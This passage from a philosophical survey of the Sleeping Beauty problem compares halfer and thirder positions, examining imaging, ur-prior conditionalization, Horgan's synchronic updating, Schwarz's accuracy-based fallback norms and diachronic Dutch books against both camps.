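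Cozic replaces conditionalization with imaging, a rule that Lewis himself introduced in 1976 for another purpose. Conditionalization spreads the probability of the excluded possibilities over all the remaining ones, in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the one remaining possibility most similar to it. When Beauty learns that it is day 1, she excludes ww2, which has probability 1/4. The most similar remaining state is ww1, where the coin also landed Tails, so ww1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and ws1 stays at 1/2. Conditionalization would have given ww1 1/3 and ws1 2/3.

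Cozic uses a fruit basket to explain why conditionalization is appropriate for learning about a fixed situation and imaging for learning that the situation has changed. Someone is sure that the basket holds an apple, a banana or both, and gives each of the three possibilities 1/3. If she learns that there is no banana in it, she should conclude that there is an apple, as conditionalization requires. But suppose she learns instead that someone has removed the banana, if there was one. The 1/3 she gave to "both" then moves to "apple only", and the 1/3 she gave to "banana only" moves to "empty". She should now have credence 2/3 in an apple and 1/3 in an empty basket, as imaging requires.

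When Beauty learns that it is day 1, she doesn't learn of any change since she woke. She only narrows down what she already knew, and Cozic concedes that his argument fails if this counts as learning about a stable situation. He answers with an example in which someone has removed both a banana and a coconut from a basket, if they were there. The owner hears first about the banana and later about the coconut. The later message also narrows down an earlier one, yet imaging still seems the right response to it. Imaging leaves the owner with a credence of 3/4 that the basket contains an apple, whereas conditionalization would make the owner certain of it.

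The parallel is weak. Removing a coconut turns a basket with one into a basket without one, so it makes sense to move the probability from the first case to the second, but nothing turns day 2 of a Tails run into day 1. If Cozic is mistaken, though, his mistake is about how to learn from evidence. He could accept Lewis's prior and still disagree with Lewis, so Milano's diagnosis does not apply to him.

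### Objections to the state space

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, denies that the centred states are legitimate outcomes, which everyone discussed so far has assumed. The usual models treat the current waking as a sample and the two days as mutually exclusive outcomes. The post objects that the days are not exclusive, because one follows the other.

Milano's point that the days exclude each other for someone located in time already answers this. "Beauty wakes on day 1" and "Beauty wakes on day 2" can both be true, but "today is day 1" and "today is day 2" cannot. If successive times could never be alternatives, Ann could not wonder whether her fogged watch now shows 7:05 or 7:06, since it will show both. The complaint about sampling is stronger. Because the days exclude each other, Beauty *can* divide her credence between them, but it doesn't follow that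 she should do so as if a random device had picked one. The post and Adlam both criticize this same weakness.

In *Sleeping Beauty*, Luna accepts centred states but doubts that they can share a probability space with ordinary ones. On this view, Beauty should have credence 1/3 that she is in a Heads waking and 1/2 that the coin landed Heads, even though she knows that either both are true or neither is. Over many runs, a third of the wakings are Heads wakings and half of the tosses land Heads. Luna argues that these frequencies belong to two separate sets of outcomes, and that combining them leads to contradiction. In simplified form, the contradiction is that if Heads has probability 1/2, then day 1 has probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, but only two thirds of wakings fall on day 1.

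Luna contrasts this with a case where the outcomes do combine. Someone tosses a coin in one room and draws a card in another from a set of three, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails". Learning that the coin and card match should lower one's credence in Heads to 1/3, because three of the six equally likely combinations remain and only one has Heads. Beauty's case differs because her waking was bound to match the coin, while the card might not have matched it.

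Milano objects to giving Heads two different priors because it would be unclear which was Beauty's real one, and that objection applies here too. Her model also gives a more specific answer. With α = β = 1/2, Heads and day 1 each have probability 1/2 before Beauty takes account of being awake, and 1/3 and 2/3 respectively afterwards. The contradiction comes from combining the earlier probability of Heads, 1/2, with the later probability of day 1, 2/3. A model with only the three waking states cannot fit both of Luna's frequencies at once, but a model with four states can, because ws2 allows that Beauty might not have been awake today, just as the coin and card might not have matched. Someone who rejects ws2 will not accept this answer, but has not shown that the two kinds of outcome are incompatible.

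In an earlier model without centred states, the dispute still depends on an assumption made in advance. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Stern published the model in *Sleeping Beauty's Credences* (2016), which Luna discusses. Beauty takes everything she is aware of at some moment after waking, down to each ache, and updates on the fact that this exact experience occurs in at least one of her wakings. If the coin lands Tails, she wakes twice, so the experience has two opportunities to occur. Suppose it is equally likely on either day, and let q be the probability that an experience from one Tails waking recurs in the other. Her credence in Heads is then 1/(3 − q), which is 1/2 if the experience is certain to recur and 1/3 if it is certain not to.

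As in Milano's model, the rule for learning stays the same and a prior probability determines the answer. But q is a probability about what will happen in the laboratory, whereas α is a probability about what day it is. A halfer who relied on q would have to claim that every ache on day 1 will return on day 2, which nobody believes. Lewis would do better to deny that Beauty's evidence is that her experience occurs in one waking or another. Luna likewise objects that Beauty knows more than this, since she knows that she is in a waking now.

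## Whether standard conditionalization survives

Milano's defence of conditionalization relies on a prior probability of 3/4 for W, the claim that Beauty is awake today. Conditionalization starts from the credences a person has just before she learns something, and the last credences Beauty had before she woke were those of day 0, so her credence in W should have been 3/4 then. But it was either 0 or 1, depending on how W is read. If W is a set of Milano's states, its probability is 0, because Beauty is certain on day 0 that it is neither day 1 nor day 2, which rules out all four states. If W is just the sentence "Beauty is awake today", its probability is 1, because she knows on day 0 that she is awake.

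### A sweater for Vienna

Milano agrees that on day 0 Beauty is certain that it is not day 1, but replies that ordinary planning has the same feature. Suppose a traveller checks the forecast for Vienna before packing. She can't yet observe that it is chilly in Vienna today, and she knows that today is not the day of her visit. Still, she has a credence that it is chilly *given* that it is the day of her visit, so she packs a warm sweater. Milano proposes that Beauty's priors have the same form, with probabilities for the states conditional on different times.

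The comparison works for a single day. On day 0 Beauty is certain that she is awake given that it is day 1, and has credence 1/2 that she is awake given that it is day 2. These are her expectations about what will happen on those days. But W doesn't specify a day. To get 3/4, Milano has Beauty suppose that it is either day 1 or day 2, and the answer is the average of 1 and 1/2 only if the two days have equal weight. The traveller needs no such weights, because she knows which day she is asking about. In discussing Reflection, Milano wrongly gives 3/4 as Beauty's credence in W on day 0.

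### One prior for all times

Milano is franker about the difficulty in her doctoral thesis. She writes that conditionalization applies only if the possibilities a person leaves open later are among those they left open earlier. Her example is Roger, who knows on Sunday that he will wake on Monday and on Tuesday, and that he won't be able to tell which day it is. On Sunday he leaves open only that it is Sunday, and on waking he leaves open only that it is Monday or Tuesday, so he can't get his waking credences by rescaling his Sunday ones. On the strict rule Roger is therefore irrational, which Milano finds harsh.

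Milano's solution is to judge all credences against one fixed probability function instead of against earlier credences. This function, often called an ur-prior, represents credences before any evidence and need not match anyone's actual credences at any time. Roger is coherent if his credences at each moment equal the ur-prior conditional on his evidence at that moment. If his ur-prior gives each of the three days 1/3, he should be certain on Sunday that it is Sunday, and on waking he should have credence 1/2 that it is Monday.

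The same method works for Beauty if the model also includes day 0. Suppose the ur-prior gives 1/6 to each of six states, Milano's four plus "Heads, and today is day 0" and "Tails, and today is day 0". On day 0, Beauty's evidence leaves only the last two, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. When she wakes, her evidence leaves ws1, ww1 and ww2, so her credence is 1/3. Calculating the second credence doesn't use the first. Milano's 3/4 is the ur-prior's probability of W given that it is day 1 or day 2.

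The ur-prior rule agrees with standard conditionalization as long as evidence only accumulates, because conditionalizing on two pieces of evidence in turn gives the same result as conditionalizing on both at once. The rules differ when a person loses evidence or when her evidence goes out of date. If someone learns that a fair coin landed Tails and then forgets it, the ur-prior rule returns her credence in Tails to 1/2, whereas standard conditionalization never lowers a certainty. Milano's thesis abstract calls her proposal "a natural extension of conditionalization", which seems right. The later article uses the standard definition, so a reader could easily miss the extension.

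The extended rule is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't constrain how a person's credences at two times are related when her evidence at those times has no possibility in common. For example, Beauty could have credence 1/2 in Heads on day 0 and 9/10 on waking if her ur-prior gave 1/4 to each day 0 state, 9/20 to ws1, 1/40 each to ww1 and ww2, and nothing to ws2. Milano excludes this by assuming separately that Heads has probability 1/2 within the two days of the experiment. That is sensible for a fair coin, but it constrains priors and is not part of the updating rule.

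### Pust's objection

Terence Horgan defended 1/3 in 2004 with an argument much like Milano's. Once awake, Beauty temporarily sets aside her knowledge that she is awake. Relative to the rest of what she knows, each of the four combinations of coin and day has a "preliminary probability" of 1/4. She then conditionalizes on being awake and arrives at 1/3. Horgan calls this synchronic updating because it all happens at one time.

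Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, objected that this neglects important facts about epistemic probability, which he takes to be the credence that would be rational in some possible epistemic situation. Beauty could not be in an epistemic situation where the coin landed Heads and today is day 2, because she would be asleep. The preliminary probability of that state is therefore 0 and that of being awake is 1, so updating on being awake changes nothing.

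Pust made this objection long before Milano's article, but it also applies to her prior. She only partly answers it with her travel insurance example. The traveller is alive and conscious when she assigns some probability to a *future* crash, whereas Beauty needs to assign some probability to being asleep *now*.

Horgan replied that the 1/4 measures how strongly the rest of Beauty's information supports the statement, so it doesn't matter whether she could ever be in such a situation. Information can support a statement that nobody could believe while it was true, such as "everyone is unconscious". Pust argued in 2013 that the most plausible account of such support conflicts with Horgan's argument. Horgan's reply seems good enough to give ws2 a positive probability, but it creates a problem for anyone defending the standard rule. If the prior measures support and is not a credence that Beauty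 once had, conditionalizing on it no longer describes how she changes her mind.

Horgan accepted that the rule was new. Horgan and Mahtani (2013) named it in the title of *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem* and presented their argument there as immune to Pust's attacks. Milano's calculation does two things that, according to Horgan (2015) in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, the new rule allows and the conventional rule does not. It uses possibilities that were not possibilities for Beauty beforehand, and it sets aside old evidence and then conditionalizes on it.

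### A prior that Beauty holds in a dream

Ackermans groups Milano's argument with Horgan's and tries to reach 1/3 without synchronic updating. In Ackermans's version, Beauty has lucid dreams, which give her a time at which to hold the prior.

If the dreaming Beauty treats the days as equally likely and independent of the coin, she gives each of the four states 1/4. This is Milano's prior, except that Beauty now actually has these credences. "The researchers wake me today" has the same truth value in the dream and at the waking, so her move to 1/3 for heads is ordinary learning.

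The dream also makes ws1 and ws2 feel the same to the dreamer, which they don't in Milano's model. Elga's restricted principle of indifference therefore applies to them and supports α = 1/2.

The day 0 problem remains, but it now arises at the step from day 0 to the dream, when Beauty goes from being certain that it is day 0 to being certain that it isn't. Ackermans argues that this change is irrelevant to the coin, because Beauty dreams however it lands. This is much easier to accept than the same claim about waking. The argument also requires the researchers to erase Beauty's memory of day 1 however the coin lands, as they do in Elga's and Lewis's versions. If they erased it only after Tails, Beauty would remember day 1 when dreaming on day 2 after Heads, so if she had no such memory in the dream, she could already rule out ws2.

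Ackermans gives an earlier version of the argument in a preprint, *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder* (2024). There Ackermans argues against double halfers as well as Lewisian halfers, and answers another of Pust's arguments, that nobody can update on a belief about "now" because they could not have had that belief earlier. Ackermans replies that "today" refers to a whole day, so the dreamer and the woken Beauty can have the same belief about today. In the 2026 paper, Ackermans doesn't mention the preprint and keeps its central argument, but concedes that the dream does not refute double halfing. The 2026 paper is therefore the better guide to Ackermans's current position.

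### Schwarz's fallback norms

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) holds instead that the threat of memory loss puts Beauty outside the scope of the ideal rule. That rule is a version of conditionalization that allows for the passage of time. On learning E, a person's new credence in A should equal her old credence that A *would be* true after the update, given that E would be. On day 0 Beauty knows that she will next wake on day 1, so this rule makes her a steadfast halfer, who wakes certain that it is day 1. If the coin lands Tails, she can't follow the rule throughout, because she will wake on day 2 again certain that it is day 1. Schwarz thinks she needs a fallback even if the coin lands Heads, since she doesn't know how it will land.

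Schwarz's fallback is to choose the waking credences that have the highest expected accuracy from the standpoint of day 0. Beauty will have these credences once if the coin lands Heads and twice if it lands Tails. If she averages the accuracy of the two Tails wakings, ws1 has weight 1/2 and the other two states have 1/4 each, which gives Lewis's answer. If she adds the two accuracies instead, all three states have equal weight and the answer is 1/3. Schwarz prefers averaging because adding would make a person ever more confident of any theory on which she keeps splitting into copies, even without relevant evidence.

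Yet Schwarz also thinks that Beauty's *evidence* on waking supports Heads only to degree 1/3, for much the same reasons as Horgan and Milano. On this view, Milano correctly calculates how strongly Beauty's present evidence supports Heads, but what Beauty should believe is a separate question about the best way to manage beliefs over time when she may lose information.

Ackermans shows that the averaging rule is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. If the researchers erase Beauty's memory of day 1 even when the coin lands Heads, then on day 3 of a Heads run she has to update directly from her day 0 beliefs again. Day 1 therefore gets only half of the weight of Heads, and the rule gives a credence of 1/3 in Heads. In Elga's version, where she forgets every waking, it gives 3/7. Ackermans also imagines that Tails leads to a million wakings and that Beauty learns the day at once on all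 but the first two. Under the rule, she should be about 99.9998 per cent sure of Heads on either of those two. Averaging only over wakings that she can't tell apart restores 1/2 in all these cases. But if Beauty also cares how accurate she will be after learning that it is day 1, the repaired rule gives about 0.42 on one common measure of accuracy. Schwarz's distinction between evidence and planning may survive these problems, but planning does not yet clearly support 1/2.

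### The book against halfers

Betting raises a second problem for Milano. A diachronic Dutch book is a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. In 1973 Paul Teller published a theorem, which he credited to David Lewis, that anyone who plans to respond to evidence in some way other than conditionalization is open to such a book. Yet thirders seem to violate conditionalization without being open to a Dutch book, and halfers seem to be open to one despite apparently obeying conditionalization.

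Christopher Hitchcock described the Dutch book against halfers in 2004, as Conitzer (2015) recounts in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Milano uses the same stakes. On day 0 a bookie offers Beauty a £15 bet on Tails at even odds, and at every waking he offers her a £10 bet on Heads at even odds. If her credence in Heads is always 1/2, she regards each bet as fair.

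| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 bet | −£15 | +£15 |
| Day 1 bet | +£10 | −£10 |
| Day 2 bet | none | −£10 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

The bookie doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't. He could sleep and wake when she does and take the same drug.

A thirder accepts the first bet but declines the second, which she values at 1/3 × £10 − 2/3 × £10, or about −£3.33. She would accept the second only if it paid £20 on Heads for every £10 she risked on Tails. With those stakes, she finishes £5 ahead if the coin lands Heads and £5 behind if it lands Tails, so she is not guaranteed to lose.

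Hitchcock also describes a Dutch book against thirders, but it works only if the second bet is offered only on day 1. Beauty pays £15 on day 0 for a ticket worth £30 if the coin lands Heads, and £20 on day 1 for a ticket worth £30 if it lands Tails. She spends £35 and gets back £30. But if she knows the bookie's plan, she can infer from the second offer that it is day 1. Her credence in Tails then drops to 1/2, and she refuses to pay £20.

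In her thesis, Milano claimed that someone who plans to conditionalize cannot fall victim to a diachronic Dutch book, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. That claim is false, as the table shows, because the Lewisian halfer in her model conditionalizes and still loses £5. In the article, Milano defends the weaker claim that conditionalizing is necessary for safety but not sufficient when the number of bets can vary. The book is not a counterexample to the Lewis–Teller theorem, because the theorem compares credences at only two times, before and after the evidence, and the book needs a third bet on day 2 if the coin lands Tails. Without that bet, Beauty would gain £5 on Tails.

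### Why thirders are safe

This concession undermines Milano's claim that the thirder avoids a diachronic Dutch book because she satisfies the standard principles of rationality. The Lewisian halfer also satisfies conditionalization in the same model, so something the halfer lacks must protect the thirder. The relevant difference between them is the value of α.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she is offered a bet that wins £x if the coin landed Heads and loses £y if it landed Tails. If her credence in Heads is α/(1 + α), she finds the bet acceptable on waking if αx is at least y. If she accepts every time, she either wins £x once or loses £y twice over the whole experiment, so on day 0 she would want to accept the bet only if x is at least 2y. The two conditions agree for all stakes only if α = 1/2.

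A value of α that is too low exposes Beauty to a sure loss, just as one that is too high does. If α = 1/4, she wakes with credence 1/5 in Heads and thinks it fair to win £10 on Tails or lose £40 on Heads. If she takes that bet each time she wakes, and also takes an even bet on day 0 that wins £30 on Heads, she loses £10 either way, even though she has conditionalized.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result about games in which each choice adds its own amount to the total and has no effect on later wakings. In these games, a thirder who considers only what her choice causes always maximizes her expected total, as calculated on day 0, while a halfer who does the same sometimes doesn't. The thirder's credence gives Tails extra weight for its extra waking, which matches the extra bet she faces on Tails. A set of bets that guarantees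 a loss must have a negative expected total, so the thirder will never accept one. This explains her immunity to sure loss better than conditionalization does, and it gives Milano a possible argument for α = 1/2 that she doesn't use.

Halfers can still deny that betting reveals their credences. Someone who is 50 per cent confident of Heads should refuse an even bet if her loss, but not her gain, will be doubled. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued along these lines in 2006. Milano objects in her thesis that this argument requires giving up the standard definition of expected value. That seems wrong, because 1/2 × £10 − 1/2 × £20 = −£5 is an ordinary expected value for the whole series of waking bets. It is harder to explain why Beauty should evaluate the whole series when deciding about one bet.

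### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory provides a reason, because it evaluates an act by what a person should expect given that she performs it, including things the act doesn't cause. If Beauty accepts the waking bet, she has good evidence that she accepts it at any other waking too. A halfer who reasons this way values the bet at −£5 and declines it. Conitzer reports that Briggs proved in 2010 that such halfers are safe from Dutch books, as are thirders who count only causal effects. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. A thirder who adopts evidential decision theory can be Dutch-booked with the £10, £40 and £30 bets above, because she counts the second waking twice, in her credence and again in the payoff.

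Conitzer drops the assumption of identical information. In his version Beauty wakes on both days, and on day 2 she doesn't remember waking on day 1. One fair coin makes her room white or black on day 1. A second fair coin decides whether her room on day 2 is grey or the opposite of day 1's colour. On day 0 she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin comes up Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if it came up Opposite. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

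Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders should both have credence 2/3 in Opposite. Someone who counts only causal effects values the ticket at 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys it here, she would also buy it in a black room. She would then gain 9 twice given Opposite and lose 24 once given Grey, for an expected gain of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys the ticket and falls into the trap.

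She could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one, but it is hard to see why the colour of the walls should matter so much. Evidential decision theory therefore protects halfers from a Dutch book in the original problem but not in this one. Conitzer blames the decision theory rather than the credences, since hardly anyone disputes that they should be 1/3 in this case.

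Poor results in a game don't always mean that the player's credences are wrong. In Conitzer's simplest example, which involves no coin, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right now always earns her an extra $100. She therefore presses Right every time and leaves with $100 when she could have had $200, even though there is nothing wrong with her credences about the day.

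Milano and Andrés Perea discuss a related problem, the absentminded driver, in *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024). To get home, the driver has to pass the first exit and take the second, but the exits look alike and at each he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he turns off at the first exit, he never reaches the second. Because his choice affects which choices he faces later, Conitzer's result about thirders does not apply to him.
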